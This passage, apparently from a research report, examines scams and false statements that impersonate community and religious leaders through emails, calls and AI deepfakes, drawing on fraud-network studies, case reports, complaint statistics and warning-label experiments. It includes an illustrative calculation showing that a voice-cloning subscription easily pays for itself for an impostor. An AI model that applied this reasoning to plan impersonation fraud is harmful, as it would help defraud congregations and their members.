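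These estimates compare people who had the same sponsor, which removes the effect of any persuasiveness the sponsor brought to every conversation. They also control for the investor's own income, age and education. The amount invested was associated with the sponsor's income relative to the investor's, but not significantly associated with the sponsor's absolute income. The effect was strongest when the sponsor earned slightly more than the investor. Rantala suggests that people may find someone of higher standing more credible, or may fear falling behind a slightly richer friend.

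On the first explanation, Rantala suggests that some investors judged whether they trusted the person describing the scheme, which was easier than judging whether they trusted the scheme itself. A convincing copy of a respected leader exploits the same shortcut. The second explanation, that people invest to keep up with others, would not help someone who imitates a bishop, since few parishioners invest to keep up with their bishop.

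However, Wincapita's sponsors had their own money in the scheme as well as their standing. The median sponsor had invested 31% of a year's income, compared with 20% for other members. Many sponsors could also point to apparent profits, because members could withdraw money after six months and the median recruit joined seven months after the sponsor. When a television journalist suggested in September 2007 that Wincapita might be a Ponzi scheme, the authorities did not visibly react, and many investors became more confident because they concluded that the club must be legitimate.

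*Trusting the Con Man* (Nash, 2013) used a survey of 559 victims of Eron Mortgage, a Canadian fraud that took $240 million from 2,285 investors between 1993 and 1997. It found that the fraud spread in three ways: Eron's owners and employees recruited investors directly, independent brokers brought in their clients, and investors unknowingly drew in friends and relatives. Victims influenced by several types of source generally lost less than the others. This may mean that a second opinion makes people more cautious even when it is favourable, or that people who consult widely are already more careful with money.

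In the same survey, victims who had done more checking before they invested tended to lose more relative to their income, probably because Eron had falsified many of the documents they looked at. The survey left out anyone whose checks had put them off investing, so it cannot show that checking is harmful in general. It does suggest that the value of a check depends on how independent its source is of whoever is being checked.

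### Whether a copied hub keeps its influence

The data only partly support the idea that a hub's influence comes from things software can copy, such as a voice. If it does, and a few hubs can carry a fraud through a whole country, as Wincapita suggests, then a stranger who copied their voices might get the same reach without recruiting anyone. Some of Wincapita's most active sponsors were active in religious communities, which suggests a comparison with impersonated clergy, but others were sales representatives and corporate managers.

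Rantala identified hubs by the number of people they had recruited. Someone who recruited 120 people may have known thousands, been unusually persuasive, or spent a lot of time recruiting. The police files do not cover people who declined an invitation, so Rantala could not separate a sponsor's willingness to spread the word from the ability to persuade. Most of the top recruiters had jobs or positions that brought them into contact with many people every day. An impersonator can copy such a person's voice but must reach people some other way, for example through a parish directory or a public video.

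The later steps pose a more serious difficulty. In theory, even a weakly persuasive idea can spread widely in a power-law network, because it soon reaches a hub, which passes it to many others. In Wincapita, the hubs believed in the scheme and kept recruiting. When a stranger impersonates a hub, the real hub has not adopted the idea and will probably object on hearing of it. The forged message reaches the leader's contacts in one large step, but after that its spread depends on ordinary members. Three quarters of Wincapita's ordinary members recruited nobody, even though the scheme offered them 200 euros of credit per recruit and a fifth of each recruit's supposed profits. Forwarding a message takes far less effort than recruiting an investor, so a forged charity appeal might spread further than these figures suggest. Still, the comparison of 15 steps with 161 does not measure how fast it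 would spread.

An impersonator can make up for weaker persuasion by sending more messages. If one recipient in a hundred paid, a rate chosen only for illustration, 12,000 messages would produce 120 victims, as many as Wincapita's busiest sponsor recruited. The impersonator would not need a hub's patience or friendships to do comparable damage. Reaching 12,000 people, however, depends more on cheap mass messaging than on the structure of a community.

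A leader's many connections can also help the victims. If hundreds of members know a pastor well enough to phone, any one of them can expose the fraud, and the pastor's warning can spread through the same network as the forgery. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Trust Busting* presents some evidence that distrust spreads this way. It describes research by Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker on the aftermath of the Madoff fraud, many of whose victims were Jewish people and organisations. Investors withdrew unusual amounts of money from financial advisers, especially in areas where many members of the affected group lived. The researchers take this as a sign that the loss of trust spread through the group's social networks. Investors also lost trust in advisers who had nothing to do with Madoff, so a community that has learned to doubt forged appeals may start to doubt genuine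 ones.

An AI copy of a leader most plausibly keeps the leader's standing in the first moments of contact. Based on the results on sponsors' age and education, this standing probably affects how much people give. But those results come from people who knew their sponsor and could talk to them again the next day. None of these researchers compared a request from a real leader with the same request from a copy, so it is unknown how much of the leader's influence a copy keeps.

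### Losses after the collapse

Victims lose more than the stolen money. In *Household Responses to Phantom Riches*, Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues (2023) linked Wincapita's investors to Finnish tax and other official records. They matched each investor with people who looked similar in the year before the investor joined, then compared the two groups' incomes over time.

Investors' income from work began to fall while the scheme was still running. Two years after joining, they earned about 1,458 euros a year less than the comparison group, apparently because they felt rich and worked less. By then the median investor had an estimated paper gain of 61,000 euros. Their income fell further after the scheme collapsed, which suggests that imaginary wealth was not the only cause, since people should then have gone back to work when it vanished. Over the nine years after the collapse, their income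 was on average 1,376 euros a year, or almost 6%, lower than it would otherwise have been.

Knüpfer and colleagues attribute the second fall mainly to financial stress. More investors received unemployment and sickness benefits, and more had consumer loans and mortgages. In police interviews, many described psychological hardship, and some spoke of suicidal thoughts. Investors also avoided mutual funds for years, although their direct ownership of shares recovered, which suggests they had become reluctant to let others manage their money.

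The researchers estimate the total loss of income at 24,080 euros per investor, nearly twice the average net investment of 12,700 euros. This assumes that the yearly loss continues until the end of a working life. The nine years they observed account for about 12,400 euros, roughly as much as the direct loss. A 2026 version by Knüpfer and colleagues again reports a 6% fall in income and a total income loss of twice the direct loss. The Review of Financial Studies has accepted the paper.

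The study covers only one scheme, whose investors were better paid and better educated than the average Finn, so poorer victims might suffer more. The first effect should not occur after a forged appeal for donations, because donors never believe they have become rich, but the second could if the loss is large enough. The Grimes County woman's loss to a false pastor was of the same order of magnitude as the average Wincapita investor's net investment.

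Rantala found that Wincapita's collapse also significantly damaged relationships between sponsors and the people they had invited, and the police files mention divorces and suicides. A pastor whose voice a stranger has copied can truthfully tell the congregation that the request came from someone else, but Wincapita's sponsors had themselves recommended the scheme to relatives or colleagues.

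## Reports of copied leaders asking for money

Impostors asked for money in pastors' names long before they could copy a pastor's voice, and many still use email. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor in Miami, sees deepfakes as the next version of the email scams that troubled churches in the early 2000s, according to the Miami Herald's *Scamming the faithful*. Whether deepfakes work better than email scams depends partly on how well the email scams already work.

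### Impersonation without a copied voice

In early October 2026, a parishioner at St. Thomas Episcopal Church in Hanover, New Hampshire, emailed the rector, Guy Collins, to ask whether he had received her gift cards. He had never asked for any. *Phishing scam costs parishioner $2,000 in gift card fraud* (Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that an impostor had emailed her in Collins's name, mentioning other church members by name and asking for help with a surprise gift because he was away at a conference. She sent photos of cards worth $1,200. After a second request she bought another $800 worth, but she reached the real Collins before sending those. At least six other parishioners told Collins they had received a similar email and ignored it.

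The conference explained why the rector could not buy the gift himself, and probably also why he wrote instead of phoning. A scammer who phoned with a cloned voice would not have to explain why he was writing.

In August 2026, someone posing as the pastor of Grace Lutheran Church in Catawba County, North Carolina, emailed members to ask for two $200 Apple gift cards. One member replied, others phoned the pastor, and nobody lost money, according to WSOC TV's *Church members targeted in scam using pastor’s name, gift card request* (2026). *New imposter scam targeting congregation of metro Detroit church* (Smith, 2026) reports that impostors had been targeting the congregation of Kirk in the Hills Presbyterian Church, near Detroit, for about a year and a half by July 2026. The woman in Grimes County lost $23,000, the largest individual loss in these church cases. A language model may have written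 some of these messages, but a short request for gift cards is easy to write without one.

Some impostors first try to find out whom to contact. Scriven (2026), in *Directories, scammers, and gift cards, oh my!*, warns United Methodist churches in the north-western United States about fraudsters who pose as pastors, bishops or visitors to get a member directory. A list of names and phone numbers would be as useful for calls in a cloned voice as for emails.

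Live callers can also do without a cloned voice, especially if the victim barely knows the real person's voice. In July 2026 Abbot Daniil (Irbits), who heads a Russian Orthodox monastery near Berlin, warned that people were calling priests on WhatsApp and posing as bishops. The callers knew details of the priests' biographies and asked about seminary. They said that Patriarch Kirill urgently wanted a meeting, then asked for either money for the trip or the text-message codes that protect bank and government accounts. Someone posing as the Moscow Patriarchate's chief administrator tried this on Daniil. Radonezh's *Мошенники начали атаковать священников под видом церковных иерархов* (2026), a Russian news report of the warning, mentions neither a copied voice nor a loss.

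A similar method worked in Spain in 2023. A man who called himself the pastor of "the town of Seville" phoned evangelical pastors and asked for help for a young man who was "far from the Lord". Several gave between €250 and €300, according to CNE.news' *Spanish pastors targeted by scam of "someone far from the Lord"* (2023). The victims lived in seven cities, so most of them probably didn't know the Seville pastor's voice.

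### Calls in a bishop's voice

About five months later, Spanish convents received similar calls, this time allegedly made with AI. Callers imitated the voices of bishops, vicars general and priests, and several nuns in Andalusia transferred large sums, according to Clerical Whispers' *Fraudsters pretend to be bishops on the phone* (2024), a blog post relaying a story from the newspaper El Diario. The calls affected at least a dozen dioceses. In the province of Jaén, a caller posing as Bishop Sebastián Chico asked nuns for €5,000 for surgery, according to Mara Gamiel's *Unholy deception* (2024), a blog post relaying a Daily Star story. Spain's Civil Guard reportedly said that callers had targeted up to 15 convents in the province within a few weeks.

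The evidence for AI in these calls is weak. Both accounts are second-hand, and the police figure covers only the number of convents, not how the callers produced the voice. A human mimic might have fooled nuns who rarely spoke to their bishop by phone. Settling the question would probably take a recording, but few people record such calls.

The July 2025 calls in the name of the archbishop of Mérida-Badajoz are better sourced, because the archdiocese itself issued the warning. It can reliably say that the archbishop did not make the calls, but it can less easily know that software produced the voice unless someone recorded a call.

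It is also unclear how much the callers obtained. The OECD entry on the case lists thirteen press articles. One headline describes an attempted fraud, another reports that the callers obtained hundreds of euros in donations, and a third reports that residents of Mérida fell victim. La Voz de Galicia reported that an impostor who sounded like the archbishop had also asked members of religious orders in several dioceses for money.

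Arrests may not establish whether callers used AI. Spanish police detained seven people whom they accuse of running frauds in the names of senior clergy, according to Zol FM's *Desarticulan en España red que se hacía pasar por altos cargos eclesiásticos*. The investigation began when a company in Navarra reported that it had transferred €8,100. The suspects are accused of fraud, money laundering, identity usurpation, forgery and membership of a criminal group, all of which prosecutors can prove without showing how anyone produced a voice.

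### Videos of well-known clergy

Video is better evidence of AI than a phone call, because a mimic can't copy a face as easily as a voice. If a recognisable priest appears on video saying something he never said, somebody must have generated or altered the footage.

Father Mike Schmitz, a Catholic priest in Minnesota with more than 1.2 million YouTube subscribers, showed his viewers several fake videos of himself in November 2025. In one, the fake Schmitz told the viewer that a "demonic human" was watching them. In another, he stood before an hourglass and warned that places for "sending prayers" were running out. The fake Schmitz urged people in a slightly robotic voice to click a link to secure a blessing, according to WIRED's *AI Deepfakes Are Impersonating Pastors to Try to Scam Their Congregations* (2026). The article gives no figure for losses.

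Even here, the extent of AI use is uncertain. More than 20 TikTok accounts posed as Schmitz, who had no verified account there. WIRED found that three of the accounts he had warned about were still active, but could not tell whether their videos were synthetic or clips of the real priest. An impostor could use genuine clips to gather followers and a fake one only to ask for money.

WIRED also mentions clergy in Alabama, New York and Florida who warned of impersonation by direct message, phone call or deepfake, and a megachurch in the Philippines that received reports of deepfakes of its pastors. An evangelical church in Nebraska posted an AI "scammer alert", and a churchgoer shared a screenshot under it of text messages supposedly from one of the church's pastors. In the Ozarks, someone broke into pastor Alan Beauchamp's Facebook account, posted a cryptocurrency trading certificate with his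 name on it and urged his congregation to join him. AI may have produced the certificate, but the stolen account was probably more persuasive, since members who checked the post's source would have found their pastor's real page.

Some videos use a leader's face to sell things. The Arquidiócesis de Panamá's *Manipulacion fraudulenta de la imagen del Arzobispo* (2025) warned of AI-manipulated videos and advertisements in which Archbishop José Domingo Ulloa Mendieta appeared to promote natural products and supposed health remedies. The video of the archbishop of Urgell similarly showed him recommending oil investments. Buyers of a useless remedy may never suspect that the endorsement was fake.

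Father Rafael Capó, a Miami priest known for videos that combine faith and bodybuilding, has over 112,000 Instagram followers. Over several years, impostors created hundreds of fake profiles of him and often asked his followers for money for an invented ministry. Hundreds of followers, including young people, wrote to him about the profiles. Capó attributes the profiles to AI, but his statement is the only evidence that AI was used. Copied photographs would have been enough to create many of them.

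### A video made for one follower

Jennifer LeClaire's case is the only one of these with both a surviving fake and a reported payment. LeClaire leads a church in Davie, Florida, and has nearly 600,000 followers on YouTube. A man named Sergio, who followed her morning prayers on Facebook, wrote to demand the phone call and prophetic counselling she had supposedly promised him, and threatened to call the police. An impostor had shown him a video in which a copy of LeClaire, apparently in her usual room at home, spoke to him directly. He had paid for what he thought was one-on-one spiritual counselling, according to the Miami Herald's *The newest church scam*, but LeClaire never found out how much.

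The fake was poor. When LeClaire posted part of it in March 2025, viewers pointed out its odd grammar and excessive blinking. She thought most people would have noticed, and that Sergio believed it because he was desperate for help and perhaps because English was not his first language. The case shows that a bad deepfake can deceive someone in Sergio's position, but it is little evidence of how convincing good ones are.

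LeClaire herself told Sergio that the video was fake, but she could not convince him. The impostor had already given him a religious reason not to believe her, telling him to be at peace because "Satan is just trying to confuse you". A call-back check works only if the victim believes the real leader over the fake one.

### Leaders outside the Christian churches

All of these leaders are Christian clergy, and most live in the United States or Spain. Fraudsters may also copy imams, rabbis, Hindu priests and the heads of migrants' associations without the cases being reported. A diocese has a press office, and a priest with a million subscribers can broadcast his own warning, but the treasurer of a hometown association may just phone the members, and the case would then not reach the news.

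Impostors target diaspora communities. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists a public warning about criminals who pose as US health insurers and Chinese police to defraud Chinese speakers living in the United States, and another about an impersonation scheme aimed at Middle Eastern students. But posing as police or an insurer exploits the authority of an outside institution, and a community's trust in its own leader may work differently.

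Among secular leaders, the clearest loss figure is for company executives. Businesses reported losing over $30 million in 2025 to AI-related frauds in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. Head teachers and association chairs who can authorise payments are exposed to much the same fraud on a smaller scale.

### Where the evidence is strongest

Set side by side, the cases with clear evidence of a loss are mostly not the ones with clear evidence of AI:

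| Case | Medium | Request | Known loss | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes County, 2026 | Email | Gift cards | $23,000 | None known |
| Hanover, 2026 | Email | Gift cards | $1,200 | None known |
| Catawba County, 2026 | Email | $400 in gift cards | None | None known |
| Orthodox priests, 2026 | WhatsApp calls | Travel money or security codes | Not reported | None known |
| Spanish evangelical pastors, 2023 | Phone calls | Help for a young man | €250 to €300 each from several pastors | None known |
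| Spanish convents, 2024 | Phone calls | €5,000 for surgery, in one case | "Large sums" | Second-hand press claims |
| Mérida-Badajoz, 2025 | Phone calls | Donations | Reports conflict, up to hundreds of euros | Archdiocese's statement |
| Schmitz, 2025 | Mass video | Click to secure a blessing | Not reported | The videos and his denial |
| Archbishop of Panama, 2025 | Mass video and advertisements | Buy remedies | Not known | Archdiocese's statement |
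| LeClaire, 2025 | Video for one follower | Payment for counselling | Amount unknown | Published clip and her denial |
| Capó, several years | Fake profiles and messages | Gifts to an invented ministry | Not reported | His own account |

AI use is better documented in mass-distributed videos of famous clergy than in cloned calls to small congregations. Anyone can examine a video afterward, and the priest it imitates can show it to a million people. None of the calls in the table has a public recording, and the cloned calls with reported losses used the voices of bishops, not a parish's own pastor. A representative of the church software company ChurchTrac has warned that a caller could use a pastor's voice to have church funds moved to another account, but the warning doesn't describe an actual case.

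The two methods also rely on different kinds of trust. Most of Schmitz's viewers have never spoken to him, but a video can reach enough people to work even if few respond. Someone who calls a congregation of 200 has few chances, and the listeners know the pastor's voice and will see him on Sunday. Success with one method is therefore poor evidence that the other will work.

### What the complaint figures count

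Complaint statistics cover many more people than news reports do, but neither of the two main US collections has a category for community leaders. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It assigns each complaint to only one of 26 crime types. A forged appeal from a pastor could count as charity fraud, phishing, or confidence fraud, which includes schemes that prey on a victim's "heartstrings". If it went to the church treasurer, it might count as business email compromise.

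The FBI also marks complaints as AI-related. There were 22,364 of these in 2025, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4%. The figures for the crime types closest to leader impersonation, with investment fraud for comparison, are:

| Crime type | All complaints | All losses | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8,649 million | 4,356 | $632 million |
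| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | 135 | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7 million |
| Charity | 662 | $7.9 million | 19 | $0.5 million |

A complaint counts as "AI-related" if it mentions AI. The label reflects what complainants suspected, and it presumably also covers people who lost money on a supposed AI trading program. It misses victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic. The FBI notes that many victims of investment fraud do not know how far AI was involved. People aged 60 and over filed at least 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones. They may encounter AI fraud less often or be slower to suspect it. The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete, since its rows add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints.

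The scam most like a copied leader asking for money is the "distress" scam, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025. Losses in the 19 AI-related charity complaints averaged about $28,000, far more than a few gift cards would cost, so either one or two large losses make up most of the total or people with small losses did not complain.

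The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received over a million reports of imposter scams of every kind in 2025, according to its statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). A later FTC press release (2026) puts the losses at $3.5 billion, including nearly $1 billion to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government. Losses to someone posing as a bishop would presumably be part of the remaining $1.6 billion or so, which the release does not break down. The release also gives no separate figure for scams that used AI.

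Adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some people twice, because the FBI passes its data to the FTC. Both totals are also far too low. In research that the FTC cites, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost US consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about sixteen times what they reported.

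### Frequency, success and cause

Incident databases cannot fill this gap, because they count news coverage. The AI Incident Database groups Schmitz's fake accounts, the Nebraska texts and the Philippine deepfakes into one entry, *Reported AI Impersonations of Pastors Used in Online Donation and Influence Scams*, based on the WIRED article alone. A rise in such entries could mean more attacks or more interest among journalists.

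The databases can also make a case look more certain than its source does. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Impersonate U.S. Pastors to Scam Churchgoers*, the fakes of Schmitz and others led to financial loss, but WIRED had documented none. In the Mérida-Badajoz entry, the software classified the article about an attempted fraud as a case of actual financial harm.

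Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many people an impostor contacted. In Hanover, one person paid and at least six ignored the email, but these counts don't give a success rate because most people who delete such an email never mention it. The followers who asked Capó whether a profile was his were the suspicious ones. The eighteen months of attempts near Detroit suggest either that somebody occasionally pays or that trying takes the impostors almost no money or effort.

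It is harder still to show that a victim paid because of the cloned voice. Sergio might have paid after a few kind text messages. The woman in Grimes County lost far more to an email than anyone is known to have lost to the fake LeClaire, but that does not show email works better, because nobody knows how many people ignored each scam. A fair comparison would send similar people the same request, half by text and half in the leader's voice.

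### What a cloned voice would have to earn

A simple calculation shows how little a clone has to achieve to be worth using. Apart from the $400, which was the request in Catawba County, the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an impostor sends a text message to all 400 members of a congregation, asks each for $400, and 1% of them pay:

400 × 0.01 × $400 = $1,600.

Each percentage point of response is thus worth $1,600. If a subscription to a cloning service costs $5, the response has to rise by

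$5 / $1,600 ≈ 0.003 percentage points

to cover it. In other words, the subscription pays for itself if the voice wins over one extra person in every 80 such campaigns. The price of the tool is no barrier.

Labour changes the result only slightly. A recorded voice message takes hardly more work to send than an email. Individual calls take longer. At three minutes each, 400 calls take 20 hours, which adds $200 at an assumed $10 an hour. To cover this, the response rate has to rise by about 0.13 percentage points, or roughly half an extra victim per campaign. Software that conducts the calls itself would lower that figure again.

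It is not known whether a cloned voice draws more responses than an email, and it could draw fewer. The fake Schmitz sounded robotic and the fake LeClaire blinked too much, while an email has no accent or rhythm for a member to find strange. If a poor clone puts off one member who would have answered an email, the impostor loses $400, the price of 80 subscriptions, and that member may warn the rest of the congregation.

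## False statements attributed to leaders

In the best-documented cloning of a community leader's voice, a January 2024 recording appeared to catch Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, in a racist and antisemitic tirade. The case involved no request for money. Two forensic analysts examined the audio, police traced it to one of his colleagues, and the case ended in a conviction.

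### The Pikesville recording

The clip lasted 42 seconds, according to NCJA, a US criminal justice association. The voice complained about "ungrateful Black kids" and about Jewish residents, used school jargon and named members of staff. Someone emailed the clip to a few teachers. According to charging documents reported by The Banner, a Baltimore news site, one of them told police that she forwarded it to the media, the civil rights organisation NAACP and a student who she knew would spread it quickly.

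By 17 January the deepfake clip was on a local crime Instagram account with hundreds of thousands of followers. The activist DeRay McKesson demanded Eiswert's dismissal in a post to nearly a million followers, and later conceded that the clip had fooled him (Taipei Times, 2024). One version approached two million views within hours, about 60 times the population of Pikesville, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

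The school system put Eiswert on leave. He received threats, and police guarded his home. So many angry people called the school that parents struggled to get through about ordinary matters. Teachers who thought the recording was genuine feared that someone had hidden microphones in the building, and one took sensitive calls in a parked car.

Eiswert told detectives on the first day that he had never said these things, that he suspected AI, and that he thought the athletic director, Dazhon Darien, was responsible. He had talked to Darien about not renewing Darien's contract, and had started investigating a $1,916 payment that Darien had authorised to his own roommate, a coach. Police believe Darien made the clip in retaliation.

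One analyst, Catalin Grigoras, found traces of AI-generated content in the clip, along with background noise added for realism. The other, Hany Farid, concluded that the clip was several recordings spliced together. On 25 April, 99 days after the clip went public, Baltimore County Police's *Athletic Director Charged in Pikesville High School AI Case* (2024) announced "conclusive evidence" that it was not authentic.

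The evidence about who made the clip came mainly from accounts and devices. Police linked Darien to the email address that sent it. After nine months they got into his phone and found that he had searched for voice cloning, paid for a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded a private 2023 conversation with Eiswert. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports these details from the statement of facts that a prosecutor read in court. The voice sample therefore came from the principal's office rather than a public speech.

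In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations, which means he accepted that prosecutors could prove the case but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. The original charges had included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, as an Associated Press story in Newsday noted. The state's attorney had already complained that the school offence carried only six months and that the law needed updating. (In November 2026 a federal court sentenced Darien to about two decades in prison for sexually exploiting children, a separate case, as WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026) reports.)

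Eiswert sued the school system and Darien. According to K-12 Dive, he alleged that the school system removed him even though his union had passed on forensic experts' doubts about the recording, and that it then failed to correct the record. The parties settled in late 2025 on undisclosed terms, The Banner reported. Eiswert now runs a middle school.

### Why a true denial failed

Eiswert promptly and correctly denied making the comments, but his denial did little to help him. When a local reporter published his union's explanation that the clip was probably AI-generated, many readers took it as an excuse. The union's head was the only official to suggest that AI was involved, while the school superintendent publicly called the comments "disturbing".

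Alfie Malone, a Baltimore postman and podcaster, tried to check the clip before sharing it. He listened to genuine recordings of Eiswert and thought they sounded the same. A cloned voice is designed to pass that test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that even without cloning, a matching voice only makes it more likely that a particular person spoke, because nobody has shown that each voice is unique.

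The doubters also had a reason to discount what Eiswert said. A denial is informative only if a guilty person would be less likely to make it. In the form of odds:

odds of a fake after the denial = odds before × P(denial | fake) / P(denial | genuine).

Calling a leader back to check a message is much better at exposing a forged request than a forged insult, because a leader who really made the insult would probably deny it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives a recording of a principal making insulting remarks a 20% chance of being fake, which is odds of 0.25. If an innocent principal always denies the remarks and a guilty one denies them nine times in ten, a denial raises the odds to 0.25 × 1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.28, a 22% chance. Now suppose the message is a pastor's request for gift cards, with the same starting odds. A pastor who had really sent it would have almost no reason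 to deny it, so suppose only one in a hundred would. A denial then raises the odds to 0.25 × 1 / 0.01 = 25, a 96% chance that the request is fake.

Months after the police announcement, a Pikesville resident talked to the BBC's reporter for several minutes as though the clip were real, until her husband reminded her that it was fake. She had already known this but was still angry. Malone had spoken that same day to a friend who had never heard that the clip was AI-generated.

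### Sermons and endorsements

The forged statements with the largest audiences imitate leaders whom few listeners have met. Soon after Pope Leo XIV's election in May 2025, a YouTube channel called "Pope Leo XIV's Sermons" had nearly a million views on 25 AI-generated videos, according to Aleteia (2025). The news agency AFP then found dozens of such pages on YouTube and TikTok. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told AFP that a new pope is a good target because people do not yet know his views or style (eNCA's *AI-generated Pope sermons flood YouTube, TikTok*). One fake drew some 32.9 million views and fooled viewers despite its AI label, while no video on the pope's official Instagram page had passed 6 million (PTV News' *AI-generated Pope sermons flood video-sharing platforms*). By October the Vatican had reported hundreds of accounts, and new ones appeared as fast as platforms removed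 the old, according to Catholic Connect's *Vatican Faces Flood of AI Deepfakes Featuring Pope Leo XIV* (2025).

Most of these sermons are bland, but the fake speech to Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, was political because it showed the pope praising him. DW's *Fact check* (2025) debunked it more than a week after the Vatican's own warning. In October 2025 Cardinal Raymond Burke declared his loyalty to the pope after AI-generated videos attributed "words of opposition" to him (The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Burke pledges loyalty to Pope Leo after fake AI videos* (2025)). Those forgeries may have been easier to believe than the praise for Traoré, since Burke is a well-known conservative and many Catholics would expect him to disagree with a pope.

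Other fakes could cause physical harm. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Bishop Spreads Harmful Medical Misinformation in Cyprus* (2026) reports that a diocese in Cyprus went to the police in June 2026 over a video in which Bishop Neophytos of Morphou appeared to give unscientific medical advice. The motive for such fakes is often unclear. The American bishop Robert Barron warned of invented stories about him, including one about a fight in a Chicago restaurant, and Zeale reports that some of these videos may be made only for advertising money. A channel started for money can still turn to politics once it has an audience.

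None of these reports shows how many viewers changed their minds. A view count includes people who laughed or scrolled past, and comments come from a small and unusual minority of viewers.

### Invented clergy

Some videos of political sermons show clergy who do not exist. In one TikTok video with over 11 million views, a furious pastor tells a congregation that billionaires are "the only minority we should be scared of". The caption places the scene in "my conservative grandma's church", and WIRED found that most commenters treated it as real. In another set of videos, bishops push immigration agents out of churches while parishioners cheer. OSV News, a Catholic news agency, noticed that many of these used the same script word for word, with a different bishop and congregation each time. Maria Briceño, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined a similar video of a priest and found no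 credible news report of any such incident.

Teachers invented with AI also attract followings outside politics and Christianity. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026) describes audiences in the millions and quotes the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda, who objects that AI "can't actually transmit spirituality".

An invented bishop is unlikely to fool parishioners who know their real one, but he may mislead distant viewers about how churches are responding to immigration. That would damage public understanding of a whole institution, and a diocese can correct it only by saying that it has no such bishop.

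### What remains after a warning

Platforms and lawmakers rely heavily on labels, which work only if people disregard a video they know is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether they do in three experiments. In the first two, Americans watched a fictional local official admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. They rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

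In the first experiment, with 175 people, those who saw a deepfake after a warning that this particular video was fake still rated guilt at 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.96, meaning that the two averages were nearly one standard deviation apart. The second experiment, with 275 people, also included unwarned viewers, a general warning that deepfakes exist, and a genuine video of an actor speaking the same lines. The control group's average was −0.29, and the others were:

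| Average guilt rating | No warning | General warning | Warning that this video is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points (d = 0.60), so the warning removed a little under two thirds of the effect. That fraction is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain saw a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Belief in her confession averaged 1.04 among people who saw the deepfake with a warning and 2.00 among people who saw the genuine version without one (d = 0.53). This experiment had no control group, so it could not measure how much the deepfake still influenced people who had been warned.

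The video still influenced participants who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that the set-up may partly explain this. The official was fictional and the video was almost the only information participants had about him, so some may have answered as if they were reading a story.

In the first experiment in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in Britain read a 399-word account of a hit-and-run crash. Most then saw a deepfake in which a witness named a politician as the driver. The video raised belief in the politician's guilt even after a warning. The warning reduced this effect considerably but did not eliminate it, accounting for about 13% of the variation in viewers' guilt scores once the researchers set aside the effect of the witness's accent.

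Spearing and colleagues varied the witness's accent to test whether a speaker's credibility matters. They expected British participants to trust a British accent more than an Indian one, but found a small effect in the opposite direction, accounting for 1% of the variation. This is perhaps because listeners notice the flaws of synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. If so, a congregation may be more likely than strangers to notice flaws in a synthetic version of its own preacher's voice. But none of the participants knew the witness, and accent is a poor substitute for trust built over years.

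Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either genuine footage of a real politician or a deepfake of the politician saying something far out of character, and questioned them three times within a week. Petrova (2026) summarises the results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* but gives no effect sizes. Most participants doubted the deepfakes, but their opinion of the politician still fell, especially among supporters. Fact-checks made people more certain that the video was fake but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

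Opponents already rated the politicians badly, so supporters' ratings had more room to drop. The result therefore does not prove that trust makes people more gullible, but it does suggest that a community's affection for its leader does not protect against the initial damage. The effect faded within a week, which is encouraging, although the Pikesville resident was still angry after several months. This difference may be because participants in an experiment do not hear their neighbours discuss the video every day.

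The deepfakes also did not change participants' views on the issues. Americans who saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters did not become more sympathetic to them. Forging a leader's endorsement may therefore hurt the leader more than it wins support for the cause. The evidence only covers statements that viewers found bizarre, and a deepfake of a bishop saying roughly what people expect of him might persuade more of them.

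It is also uncertain how much of the harm depends on video or audio. *Can deepfakes manipulate us*, a 2025 review, found that many experiments lacked a comparison with ordinary false text, and concluded that speculation about deepfakes had far outpaced evidence. An anonymous letter accusing Eiswert of making the same remarks might also have caused trouble, though it seems unlikely to have reached two million people in an afternoon.

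### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

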